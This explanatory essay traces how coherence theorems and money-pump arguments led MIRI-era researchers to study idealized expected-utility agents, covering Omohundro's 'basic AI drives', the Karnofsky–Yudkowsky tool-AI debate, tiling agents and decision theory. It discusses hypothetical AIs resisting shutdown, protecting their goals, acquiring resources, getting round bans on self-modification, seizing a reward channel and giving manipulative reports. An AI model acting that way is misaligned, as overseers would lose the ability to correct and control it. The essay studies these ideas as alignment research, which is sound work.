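# Why coherence theorems led early AI-risk researchers to study idealized agents rather than machine learning

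## Expected utility, coherence theorems and two ways to study AI safety

Expected utility theory is the standard mathematical account of how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. The chooser gives each possible outcome a number, called its utility, for how desirable it is, weights each number by the outcome's probability, and takes the option with the highest total. Economists and philosophers developed the theory in the twentieth century, mostly with human choosers in mind. From about 2007, a small group of researchers worried about advanced artificial intelligence argued that any sufficiently capable AI would look to humans like an expected-utility maximizer, meaning that an observer could describe its choices as following the theory's rule. They therefore wrote about future AI in terms of utility functions, and much less about the learning algorithms that might produce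 it.

They cited what they called coherence theorems in support. These are mathematical results that, as the researchers read them, show that an agent who does not fit the expected-utility description can fall into a dominated strategy, meaning that some available alternative is never worse and sometimes better by the agent's own preferences. The coherence argument is the inference from such results that advanced AI will look like an expected-utility maximizer. Whether any theorem shows what the researchers took it to show is disputed, mainly because of an axiom called completeness.

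Most of the group worked at or near the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, formerly called the Singularity Institute. Under that earlier name, it published Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a design for a benevolent AI. Yudkowsky became the institute's best-known researcher. In the 2016 Stanford talk behind MIRI's *AI Alignment*, he said the institute studied AIs more advanced than any that then existed, and good enough at making decisions to further their goals that they would be a cause for concern.

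### Preferences, lotteries and utility functions

A preference is a comparison between two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines strict preference and indifference in terms of weak preference. An agent weakly prefers B to A when it regards B as at least as good as A. If it also regards A as at least as good as B, it is indifferent between them; otherwise, it strictly prefers B. A lottery is an option that yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability, and those outcomes may themselves be lotteries.

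A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. To rank outcomes that are certain, any numbers in the right order will do. Ranking gambles by their average utility also requires the gaps between the numbers to be meaningful. For example, a fifty-fifty gamble between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, and one between outcomes numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, so it now ranks above the first.

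Lotteries supply the gaps. Suppose someone ranks three holidays, with Amsterdam worst, Bangkok in the middle and Cardiff best. Offer a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that gives Cardiff with probability *p* and Amsterdam otherwise, and adjust *p* until the person is indifferent. If that happens at 3/4, Bangkok sits three quarters of the way up the scale. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, its utility is 0.75; with Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, it is 4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer. The expected utility of a lottery *L* is then the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's utility times its probability:

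EU(*L*) = *p*₁*u*(*O*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*O*₂) + … + *p*ₙ*u*(*O*ₙ)

This procedure takes for granted that people value lotteries by their expected utility. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to do without the assumption, by placing four conditions on preferences alone:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
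- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then a lottery that gives B with some probability and C otherwise is at least as good as one that gives A with that probability and C otherwise.

By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent ranks all lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. That function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

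In the proof, completeness and transitivity rank the outcomes from worst to best. Continuity guarantees that each outcome in between has a matching lottery over the worst and the best, as Bangkok did, and the chance of the best outcome in that lottery becomes the outcome's utility. Independence means that replacing each prize in a complicated lottery with its matching lottery makes the whole neither better nor worse. Combining the probabilities then reduces every lottery to a single chance of getting the best outcome instead of the worst, and that chance equals the lottery's expected utility.

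Some people find continuity too strong because they would refuse any gamble between death and a gain of $10, whatever the odds. The Encyclopedia replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

The theorem does not require the agent to represent numerical utilities internally. Yudkowsky illustrates this in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) with a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. If he accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life, refuses every option above $600,000, and is offered nothing in between, an observer can describe him equally well as pricing a life at $510,000 or at $590,000. The administrator himself may find the idea of pricing a life abhorrent. When MIRI's researchers wrote that an AI would behave "as if" it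 had a utility function, they meant that an outside observer could describe its behavior in this way.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's agent knows the probabilities it faces. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem uses more axioms to derive both a utility function and a probability function from the agent's preferences, so it also covers agents who must estimate probabilities themselves. The Dutch book is a separate argument about beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that if an agent's betting odds break the axioms of probability, some set of bets at those odds guarantees a net loss to one side. In its worked example, someone who is 51% confident in a claim and 51% confident in its denial pays $1.02 for a pair of bets that returns exactly $1.

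### The taxi rides and the switch

MIRI's writers usually began with stories about an agent that loses money because its preferences are inconsistent, rather than with axioms. Two of these stories recur throughout the literature.

*Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, for which Yudkowsky wrote, illustrates the simpler argument with a traveller in Berkeley. The traveller prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, and will pay $50 for a taxi to act on any of these preferences. After three rides the traveller is back in Berkeley, $150 poorer, with the same reasons to set out again. The example comes from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who used Memphis, New York and Chicago in a 2008 conference talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009).

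The traveller's preferences violate the transitivity axiom. The traveller prefers San Jose to San Francisco and San Francisco to Berkeley, so San Jose should be at least as good as Berkeley, yet the traveller strictly prefers Berkeley. No utility function can represent these preferences, because Berkeley's utility would have to be greater than itself. Calling the round trip wasteful also assumes one preference outside the cycle, that the traveller would rather have $150 than not. Given that preference, staying put dominates the round trip. Any consistent ranking of the three cities would prevent the loss, so the example does not show which city the traveller should like best.

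Independence fails less visibly. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published choices between gambles in which many people's answers, each sensible enough alone, fit no utility function together. Yudkowsky adapts them as follows:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $1 million for certain | 90% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |
| Second choice | 50% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 45% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

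Most people take A in the first choice and B in the second. If getting nothing has a utility of zero, choosing A first means that *u*($1 million) is greater than 0.9 × *u*($5 million). Choosing B second means that 0.45 × *u*($5 million) is greater than 0.5 × *u*($1 million), and doubling both sides gives the reverse of the first inequality. Caution about money does not explain the conflict, because the two inequalities contradict each other however much more a person values the first million than the next four.

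The second choice is the first with both probabilities halved. It is equivalent to tossing a coin, getting nothing on heads and facing the first choice on tails. The added chance of getting nothing is the same for both options, so independence requires the agent to prefer the same option in both choices.

Yudkowsky turns the violation into a loss by adding a switch with positions A and B, which starts at A. A coin toss will decide whether the agent plays at all. Before the toss, the agent faces the second choice, prefers B, and pays a cent to move the switch. If the coin lands tails, the game goes ahead. The agent now faces the first choice, prefers A, and pays another cent to move the switch back, so it has lost two cents and the switch is where it began. If the coin lands heads, the agent doesn't play and has lost one cent for no gain. It would have done better in both cases by leaving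 the switch alone.

Many people who see this still don't think the original choices were irrational. They usually argue that the first choice risks leaving them with nothing when they could have had a guaranteed million, whereas in the second choice both options could leave them with nothing. Yudkowsky grants that a person can value the feeling of certainty for its own sake, and that this value falls outside the expected-utility formalism. But he doubts that a minute of comfort is worth giving up a good chance at another $4 million, if the person would really have had a use for the money.

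### Representation theorems and money-pump arguments

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result is a representation theorem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a utility function represents an agent's preferences if the agent weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has at least as high an expected utility. The theorem identifies the preferences for which such a function exists, and it does not involve trades or losses. If an agent breaks one of the axioms, no utility function represents its preferences, but whether the agent loses anything as a result remains an open question.

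Money-pump arguments address the open question. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with less than it started with. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson sets a demanding standard for these arguments in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). They must show that an otherwise rational agent would end up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew the whole set-up in advance. If the agent didn't know the set-up, its loss might show only that someone else was better informed.

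The taxi story, as usually told, does not meet the standard. A traveller who knows that exactly three rides are on offer can reason backward from the last. Once in San Jose, the traveller would pay to return to Berkeley, so taking the ride from San Francisco to San Jose means ending up in Berkeley with less money. The traveller prefers San Francisco to Berkeley and will therefore refuse that ride. The traveller takes only the first taxi, stays in San Francisco and avoids the money pump.

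Gustafsson's repair is to ask for the money first. In the three-city example, the traveller starts in Berkeley and may pay a small fee to stay there. A traveller who declines may go to San Jose, and one who declines that too may choose between San Francisco and staying in Berkeley for free. Accepting any offer ends the series. At the last step, the traveller would pick San Francisco. Foreseeing this, the traveller would pick San Jose at the step before. Foreseeing that in turn, the traveller pays the fee at the start, because Berkeley minus the fee is still preferable to San Jose. Refusing all three offers would have kept the traveller in Berkeley for free.

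Even the repaired version needs assumptions about how the agent decides, including that at each step it considers only what it can still reach. A traveller who could decide at the outset to refuse three times, and then stick to that plan, would pay nothing. Gustafsson rejects this escape, but the money pump depends on an argument against it, while the proof of the representation theorem does not. The switch example has the same weakness, since an agent who foresees the second cent has no reason to pay the first. Gustafsson builds a more elaborate series of choices that exploits that agent as well. He considers his money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence compelling, but says he has only something close to a compelling one for continuity.

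Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI safety, emphasizes the distinction in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He adds that the two literatures draw different conclusions from the same money-pump arguments. Philosophers infer that rational agents ought to satisfy an axiom, while AI safety researchers infer that advanced AIs will. Yudkowsky acknowledged part of the gap in a footnote to his essay, where he concedes that its demonstrations are not theorems, only intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist. For an actual theorem, he refers readers to Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which concerns rules for choosing actions based on observations. Roughly, such a rule is undominated only if it maximizes expected utility under some assignment of probabilities.

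### Ideal agents and trained systems

This mathematics describes agents in the abstract, so it suits AI safety research that asks how an ideal agent would reason and what it would do with a given goal. In his Stanford talk, Yudkowsky gave the example of a robot whose utility is 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. If the robot maximizes expected utility, it will keep adding water after the cauldron looks full, because it can never be perfectly certain that the cauldron is full, and another bucket makes it very slightly more likely. This argument depends on the robot's utility function, its available actions and the laws of probability, but not on how the robot was built.

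A machine-learning researcher would instead start with a training method and ask what sort of system it produces. In Q-learning, for instance, a program estimates how much future reward each action will bring in each situation, and corrects these estimates by trial and error. The researcher might reward a program whenever a trial ends with a full cauldron, run many thousands of trials, and then study the result. The trained program might keep pouring forever, stop at the water level that was usual in training, or move erratically in a workshop with a different layout. Because the reward is part of the training process, the researcher would also need to find out whether the trained program has anything like a utility function over cauldrons.

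Conclusions about ideal agents apply to any future AI that resembles one, whatever its design, but they are of doubtful use for AIs that don't. Researchers can test findings about trained systems on AIs that already exist, but a new training method may make those findings obsolete.

MIRI chose the first approach, and Yudkowsky gave the coherence argument as the reason. He told the Stanford audience that an agent advanced enough to have lost most of its self-defeating habits will behave as if it had consistent utilities and coherent probabilities. He said this justified talking about utility functions instead of Q-learning. Eight years earlier, Omohundro had also argued without assuming a particular design, saying that neural networks, theorem provers and genetic algorithms would all come under the same pressures. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, both affiliated with MIRI, kept that generality in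 *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, which set out to formalize his claims about AI systems "of any design."

In the Stanford talk, Yudkowsky also gave a different reason to study ideal agents. He asked whether anyone would know how to write a program that rewrites its own code while reliably keeping its original goal, even on a computer with unlimited power. If no one would, the obstacle is confusion about the problem itself, which faster hardware will not remove. This reason does not depend on money-pump arguments, and a researcher could accept it while doubting that advanced AI will maximize anything.

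## 2007–2013: Self-improving machines as rational economic agents

Omohundro came to the coherence argument from software engineering. His company, Self-Aware Systems, was trying to build programs that improve their own code. In the *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007), he began with failures in human-written code, such as the overflow error that destroyed a $500 million Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. A program that writes programs must choose algorithms and divide up memory without knowing exactly what inputs will arrive. Omohundro proposed treating these choices as decisions under uncertainty and making them by maximizing expected utility.

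Suppose two programs share a fixed amount of memory, *S*, and the aim is to minimize their total running time. Let *T*₁ and *T*₂ be their running times, each of which falls as the program gets more memory, but by less and less. If the first program gets *s*, the best division satisfies

*T*₁′(*s*) = *T*₂′(*S* − *s*)

which means that a little more memory would speed up both programs equally. If another megabyte would save the first program three seconds and the second only one, moving a megabyte to the first saves about two seconds overall. Omohundro called this the Resource Balance Principle and applied it to computer hardware, companies and the relative sizes of the heart and lungs.

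Omohundro used expected utility as a rule for designing AI systems before he used it to predict how they would behave. The systems he wanted to design would have formal models of their own code and hardware. None existed yet, though he knew of at least five groups trying to build one. In his 2007 paper on self-improving AI and in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), he went much further and argued that AIs of every design would end up as rational economic agents.

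### Omohundro's argument, step by step

"The Basic AI Drives" defines an AI as a system that has goals and tries to accomplish them by acting in the world. Improving its own code is unusually valuable to such a system because it makes every later action more effective. Omohundro concluded that any sufficiently powerful AI would try to improve itself, and he doubted that designers could prevent it. An AI barred from editing its code could run improved code through an interpreter, build a second system with the improved design, or hire someone to act for it. This conclusion is a prediction about what a capable planner would find useful, not a result derived from a theorem, and it assumes that the AI plans far ahead and can change itself without using too many resources.

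Omohundro used the theorem in the second step, where the AI removes its own inconsistencies. He thought the classical axioms were a weak basis for forecasting, since an AI that developed in some complicated way might not obey them. In the *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), he described restating the results in terms of "vulnerabilities." A vulnerability makes an agent use up space, time, matter or free energy (energy that can do useful work) for no benefit by its own standards. One kind comes from circular preferences, as in the taxi rides. The others involve bets, either at known odds, as in roulette, or at odds the agent must estimate, as in a horse race. According to his theorem, an agent with no vulnerabilities must behave as if it maximizes expected utility, using some utility function and some probabilities.

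That result doesn't show whether a real AI would get rid of its vulnerabilities. Omohundro thought it would, because it could modify itself. He told the audience about a bird that attacked its reflection in a shiny car bumper for hours, and came back every day for a month. Natural selection would have removed the habit if the bird's ancestors had lived among such bumpers, but it corrects only mistakes that have led to fewer offspring. Competitors in a market likewise exploit only the mistakes they find. A self-improving AI could search its own design for vulnerabilities that had not yet caused any losses.

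In his 2008 talk, Omohundro added that the AI would repair its inconsistencies if doing so did not take too many resources. Searching a large program for every inconsistency takes computing time, and an AI that expects to lose two cents once in a century has little reason to bother. The argument therefore supports a tendency toward coherence where incoherence causes substantial losses, rather than perfect coherence. It also doesn't cover a machine that never modifies itself, unless something else does the repairing. *Autonomous Systems Will Be Approximately Rational* (2013), published on Omohundro's site, assigns that role to the designers. It argues that people who build a missile-defense controller will want it to choose its targets consistently, and will therefore build it to maximize expected utility.

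Omohundro's third step was to argue that the AI would represent its utility function explicitly. The theorem doesn't require this, and his reason was again self-modification. Goals that are only implicit in a complicated program may not survive a rewrite, so an AI that expects to be rewritten should first work out what its goals are. *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, quotes this argument and questions why a program that merely happens to make good decisions, with no explicit goals behind them, would look for any. Omohundro had no answer to this objection because his definition excludes such programs from the start.

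An AI with an explicit utility function would then protect it. Omohundro imagined an AI that loves books and that an arsonist has altered to burn them. The AI judges the proposed change by its present goal, and by that standard the change ruins its whole future. He allowed three exceptions:

- The utility function might refer to itself, for example by rewarding the AI for storing a different function.
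- It might take up so much storage that deleting unused parts would pay.
- An AI in a conflict might give itself a taste for retaliation and reveal it, to deter attackers. Omohundro credited this case to the researcher Carl Shulman.

The last step is to argue that a rational agent would usually protect itself and acquire resources. A chess-playing robot can't win games once it is switched off, so it has a reason to resist. More matter and energy would help it win more games, as they would help with almost any goal. These conclusions don't follow from the theorem, which is compatible with any consistent preferences, including a preference for being switched off. Omohundro didn't claim that they did. He called the tendencies "drives" because he expected them under most utility functions, and he thought a careful choice of utility function could counteract them.

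Two of the steps conflict, because an AI that wants to protect its goals has a reason to leave its code alone if it can't be sure that its improved version will share them. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues on such grounds that self-improvement is less likely than most accounts of AI risk assume. Omohundro answered that an AI would study itself closely before making changes, but this would resolve the conflict only if such study could establish what a more capable successor will do.

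### Yudkowsky's case against opaque methods

Yudkowsky approached the same problem as a designer. He wanted to build what he called Friendly AI, which would keep its beneficial goals while rewriting itself many times. In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), he described an AI that makes a billion successive modifications to itself. If each modification had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting the AI's goals, the goals would survive all of them only about 37% of the time. No feasible amount of testing could show that the error rate was low enough, so Yudkowsky looked to mathematical proof.

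Yudkowsky judged the leading AI techniques by this standard in a chapter on AI as a global risk, also published in 2008. He objected that users of neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on numerical weights adjusted by training, had no idea how the networks made their decisions and no easy way to find out. Evolutionary programming varies programs and keeps the ones that score best. The resulting code usually does what its designers asked under the conditions they tested, but it may also do something else. He considered this technique intrinsically unsuited to Friendly AI, however powerful it became.

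The chapter also includes a story, probably apocryphal, about a neural network that the US Army trained to spot camouflaged tanks. It did well on photographs that the researchers had held back from training, but failed when the Pentagon tried it. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather. This failure doesn't depend on self-modification or expected utility. A network with no goals can learn the wrong distinction, and its opacity makes the mistake hard to notice.

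Yudkowsky was also unimpressed by the common argument that neural networks had potential because they resembled the brain. In 2008 blog posts, he wrote that a program's resemblance to the brain in some respects was little reason to expect it to do what brains do.

His objections had several grounds. The tank story is about checking what a system has learned. The objection to evolutionary programming assumes repeated self-modification and a goal worth preserving, but that goal could be a rule or a list of tasks instead of a utility function. Coherence is relevant mainly to his prediction of what would happen if people built a powerful AI without understanding it. In a passage that the LessWrong post also quotes, he predicted that the AI would first improve itself haphazardly, and that its values might drift in the process. Later it would be able to make improvements guaranteed to preserve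 its values, and whatever values it had by then would be permanent. If that is right, a theory of the finished agent is more useful than a theory of the method that produced it. But the theorem alone doesn't establish the prediction, because an agent can be coherent at every moment and still have values that change.

### Karnofsky's tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the most prominent early challenge to this picture in a long critique of the Singularity Institute, published in May 2012. In one part, reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), he accused the institute of neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The user can take it, change the settings or ignore it.

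In Karnofsky's scheme, agents and tools both begin by calculating which action would maximize some parameter, given a set of data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool reports it along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. He argued that programmers can separate the two steps in nearly all modern software, and that tools should therefore be the default picture of artificial general intelligence (AGI). He also argued that Google Maps has no reason to trick its user because it isn't trying to increase anything, though he granted that one could fit a utility function to what it does, as one could to any set of actions.

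Karnofsky anticipated the reply that self-improvement would turn a tool into an agent. He answered that programmers could run a tool through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and get a better tool at the end. If the tool needed more data, it could recommend collecting the data instead of collecting it itself. Some people had told him that developers would build agents anyway, to outrace their rivals. He thought anyone that reckless would also ignore a theory of Friendly AI, so security measures would be needed to stop them. He also pointed out that Omohundro had defined AI as having goals it acts on, which was the premise in dispute.

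Yudkowsky had partly addressed the question in 2008 in *Dreams of Friendliness*, which argues that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think. Good answers are a tiny fraction of possible answers, and something has to direct the search toward them. A "goal" in this sense is the target of a search, and a system can have one without maximizing utility over the state of the world. Karnofsky found the passage vague and said it didn't explain why such a search couldn't run in tool mode.

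The post has a better argument about specifying the AI's goal. Suppose the designers assign infinite negative utility to any effect on the world except through answers. A spinning hard drive moves nearby objects very slightly, so every option has some forbidden effect. All options then have an expected utility of minus infinity, and the rule can't rank them. The designers wrote this goal in terms of expected utility, so the example doesn't assume that the AI would have become a maximizer by itself.

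Later in 2012, Yudkowsky replied directly to Karnofsky, concentrating on what a useful tool would have to contain. Karnofsky had sketched a program that tries every possible action, predicts and scores each outcome, and reports the best action. Yudkowsky answered that no real planner can try everything. Even a route planner may use shortcuts that guarantee only a path within a known factor of the best one, so its answer depends on both the shortcuts and the scoring rule. Harder problems need more than a faster search. To show that 20 moves are enough to solve any Rubik's Cube, people had to do original mathematics and write new programs. A tool that outdid them would need to be able to do the same.

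Reporting the result raises further problems. A tool might recommend a DNA sequence for a cancer-curing protein when no human could verify that the protein would fold as predicted. Scoring the tool on the accuracy of its reports can also go wrong. In a LessWrong commenter's example, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the tool reports that he will certainly die soon. He despairs and ends his life, which makes the prediction accurate and gets rid of the disease at no cost. Scoring reports by their results instead would favor false reports that lead people to do what the tool rates as good.

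Yudkowsky also disputed the claim that most software only gives advice. Cars adjust their fuel mixture without asking the driver, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. He concluded more broadly that choosing between tools, agents and other designs was a job for specialists in Friendly AI. The institute's staff later described a self-improving maximizer as only one of the approaches such specialists would consider.

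Very little of this relied on the coherence argument. Yudkowsky worried about a powerful search guided by a badly specified criterion, and that worry applies equally to a planner whose preferences are inconsistent. He didn't claim that a tool would lose money until it became a utility maximizer, and he said that no general planner would come near the one optimal answer. Omohundro's picture mattered only to Yudkowsky's view that it was unlikely, though not impossible, that anyone could build a smarter-than-human tool that didn't improve itself.

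The reply also gave a different reason for studying ideal agents. Yudkowsky's example was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an agent that uses unlimited computing power to maximize its expected reward. Because Hutter defined AIXI in equations, a trained reader could work out that it would try to seize control of its own reward channel. When a design is described in English, its inventor can answer an objection by saying he meant something else. On this argument, an idealized agent is useful because it is precise enough for others to find its faults, whether or not real AIs converge on it.

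In the comments, Karnofsky suggested running something like AIXI as a tool. Yudkowsky objected that AIXI combines the predictions of a vast number of programs, and that nobody would know what their internal states represented. He compared it to the entry that won the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, by blending 107 algorithms. Karnofsky suspected that the winning entry's engineers had good ways to see why it made its recommendations. By then the two men were disagreeing about whether people could understand what complicated software was doing, which the expected-utility theorem doesn't address.

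### Armstrong on satisficers

Satisficing seems to be another way to avoid the dangers of maximizing. A satisficer may act in the world, but it accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a set threshold. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in 2011 that such an agent has no reason not to become a maximizer. In his example, an agent's utility is the number of paperclips it makes, and its threshold is 9. A 90% chance of ten paperclips satisfies it, since the expected utility is 0.9 × 10 = 9.

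For a given utility function *U* and the same options, Armstrong compared the results of having each kind of agent in charge:

E[*U* | maximizer] ≥ E[*U* | satisficer]

A maximizer always takes the option with the highest expected utility, whereas a satisficer sometimes takes a lower one. So if a satisficer has any plan that reaches its threshold, turning itself into a maximizer will normally reach it too. For an agent that can easily rewrite itself, becoming a maximizer may be simpler than working out how to make paperclips. Armstrong allowed an exception for cases where other agents punish maximizers.

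Armstrong's argument shows that a satisficer would accept the change, but not that it would prefer it. Making ten paperclips in the ordinary way is just as acceptable, and the agent's choice depends on the order in which it considers the options. Quantilizers, a later design, specify how an agent should pick among good options. Armstrong's argument did establish that limited ambition alone offers no protection once an agent can modify itself or build other agents. It needed no money pump, since a satisficer that stays as it is loses nothing by its own standards.

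### The tiling agents paper

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff stated the problem of trustworthy self-modification mathematically. Their paper on "tiling" agents starts from Omohundro's observation that an agent can pursue its goal by building another agent with the same goal. An agent tiles if it approves successors that resemble it, and those successors approve similar ones in turn, like a repeating pattern of floor tiles.

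The simplest agent in the paper has a goal, *G*, that it either achieves or doesn't. It takes an action only if it can prove, within a formal theory *T*, that the action achieves *G*. Suppose it considers building a more capable successor that follows the same rule. It can prove that the successor will act only when *T* proves that the action achieves *G*. To approve the successor, it must also conclude that those actions really will achieve *G*, which requires trusting whatever *T* proves.

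A theorem published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955 blocks that last inference. Write □φ for the statement that *T* proves φ. Löb's theorem is then:

If *T* proves (□φ → φ), then *T* proves φ.

A consistent theory can therefore prove "if φ is provable in this theory, then φ is true" only for statements it already proves. The agent can't get around this by checking the successor's actions one at a time, because it doesn't know in advance what a more capable agent will do. MIRI later called this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection and added it to its research agenda. The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory, if *T* proves that theory sound. But each later successor must use a weaker theory still, and a finite supply of theories eventually runs out.

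Yudkowsky and Herreshoff gave technical ways around the obstacle, including an endless sequence of theories in which each one trusts the next, but they regarded these as partial solutions. They described their extension to probabilities and expected utility as very crude, and left open how a self-modifying agent should decide under uncertainty.

Other work at MIRI also concerned self-reference in logic. In October 2013, MIRI's staff told Karnofsky that Paul Christiano had been developing a probabilistic metamathematics that came out of a workshop the previous November (Open Philanthropy, *Conversation about MIRI strategy*, 2013). Yudkowsky's next task was to describe a set of open problems in Friendly AI.

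The tiling paper took its subject from Omohundro, but its central difficulty comes from Löb's theorem and does not depend on any theorem about expected utility. The difficulty's relevance to real AI depends mainly on the assumption that an AI will approve its successors by reasoning about them and will require something close to proof. An AI built from neural networks might instead replace itself by training a new network and testing it. It would then avoid the difficulty in this form, but would still have no guarantee that its successor shared its goals.

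## 2014–2015: A research agenda about ideal agents

In December 2014, MIRI released a technical research agenda that collected its open problems. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) began with three questions about smarter-than-human AI: how to create an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, how to specify beneficial goals formally, and how to make sure the agent cooperates while its programmers fix their mistakes. The first question led to four research topics, grouped as highly reliable agent design: realistic world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection. The second led to value specification and the third to corrigibility.

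The report's original title was *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. MIRI renamed it in July 2016 to distinguish the agenda from a second one it was about to pursue in parallel, according to an update to its *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). Each of the six topics had a supporting paper, and MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced the last of them in January 2015.

### Realistic world-models

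The first topic is how a machine can learn about a world that contains it. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff described an ideal learner that is separate from the world it observes and predicts the next bit in a stream. It treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about the source of the bits, gives simpler programs more weight, and discards any program that contradicts the bits so far. No real computer could run the full procedure, but it defines ideal prediction.

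An AI runs on hardware inside the world it studies, so its hypotheses have to include the AI itself. Soares and Fallenstein asked which hypotheses do this, what makes one simpler than another, and how to score the learner. They called this problem naturalized induction. A machine that only made predictions would face it too, so the problem doesn't involve utility.

A related problem, ontology identification, arises only for an agent with a goal. Suppose the goal is to make diamond, defined as carbon atoms with covalent bonds to four other carbon atoms. The agent's model of the world may at first contain atoms but, after it learns more physics, only protons, neutrons and electrons. It then has to identify diamond in a model that has no entry for carbon. An agent like AIXI doesn't have this problem because its goal is a reward signal that it observes directly.

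Such an agent was scored by how much diamond it made, as a maximizer would be. But an agent that wanted exactly one diamond, or that followed a rule against destroying them, would also have to recognize diamonds. The same problem arises for any agent whose goals concern the outside world.

### Decision theory

The second topic is a difficulty with the rule that an agent should work out what would happen if it took each available action, then choose the one with the highest expected utility. The rule seems complete, but a deterministic program will take exactly one action, so applying the rule requires considering worlds in which the same program, in the same situation, does something else.

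The agenda's example is a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. If both players cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Causal decision theory, the standard academic account, judges an action by what it causes. The agent can't affect its copy's choice, so it assumes some fixed probability *p* that the copy will cooperate:

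- Cooperating gives 2*p*.
- Defecting gives 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1.

Defecting is better by 1 whatever *p* is. The copy reasons identically, so both defect and each gets 1. But two copies of a deterministic program can't choose differently, so the only possible results were 2 each or 1 each.

Many decision theorists consider defection rational. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) disagreed and favored updateless decision theory, in which an agent considers what would happen if its algorithm gave a certain answer everywhere it runs. If the algorithm's answer is "cooperate," both copies cooperate.

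An older alternative, evidential decision theory, treats the agent's own action as evidence about the world. An evidential reasoner would cooperate with its copy, but it can be blackmailed. In one example, an AI that trades stocks sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the AI perfectly, finds out whether the scandal is real. The researcher sends a letter demanding $100 million only if either there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or there is a scandal and the AI will refuse. The letter also explains how the researcher decided to send it.

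An evidential reasoner that receives the letter treats paying as evidence that there is no scandal and refusing as evidence that there is one. It expects to lose $100 million if it pays and $150 million if it refuses, so it pays, even though paying can't affect whether there is a scandal. An AI that would pay gets the letter whenever there is no scandal, which is 99.6% of the time, and loses about $100 million on average. An AI that would refuse gets the letter only when there is a scandal, and loses $0.6 million on average.

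A causal reasoner refuses this demand but is vulnerable to another. The researcher can plant a computer virus that will cost both sides at least $150 million unless the AI pays $100 million within a day. Once the virus is in place, paying is cheaper than refusing, so the AI pays. The researcher plants the virus only because the AI will reason this way.

These stories resemble money pumps, because someone exploits a predictable flaw in how the agent chooses. But all the agents in them already have consistent utilities and probabilities. The expected-utility theorems assume that each option's possible outcomes are given, while this research was about how an agent should work them out. The theorems therefore don't show which of the causal, evidential and updateless accounts is correct.

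The research also did not depend much on utility functions. In a footnote, Soares and Fallenstein assumed von Neumann–Morgenstern preferences "for simplicity" and added that the problems arise however an agent's preferences are encoded. Their paper *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* gave an algorithm that needs only a ranking of outcomes. It starts with the best outcome and looks for a proof that some action leads to it, moving to the next best if it finds none. When it plays against its copy, it finds no proof that it can get a payoff of 3, then proves that cooperating leads to 2, and cooperates.

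The same algorithm can give absurd advice about other programs. For example, suppose a program always picks Low, although High would earn 3, Medium 2 and Low 1. One can prove that it never picks Medium. In standard logic a false premise implies anything, so one can also prove that if it picks Medium, it earns 3. If the algorithm considers Medium before High, it will recommend Medium. Researchers could rule out this failure when the algorithm evaluates an agent that runs the same algorithm, but they had no general theory of what would happen if a program did something it provably doesn't do.

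This work later led to functional decision theory. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presented the theory in the *Journal of Philosophy*. *On Functional Decision Theory*, written by a referee of a different paper on the theory by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that their account is mistaken.

### Logical uncertainty and trust in successors

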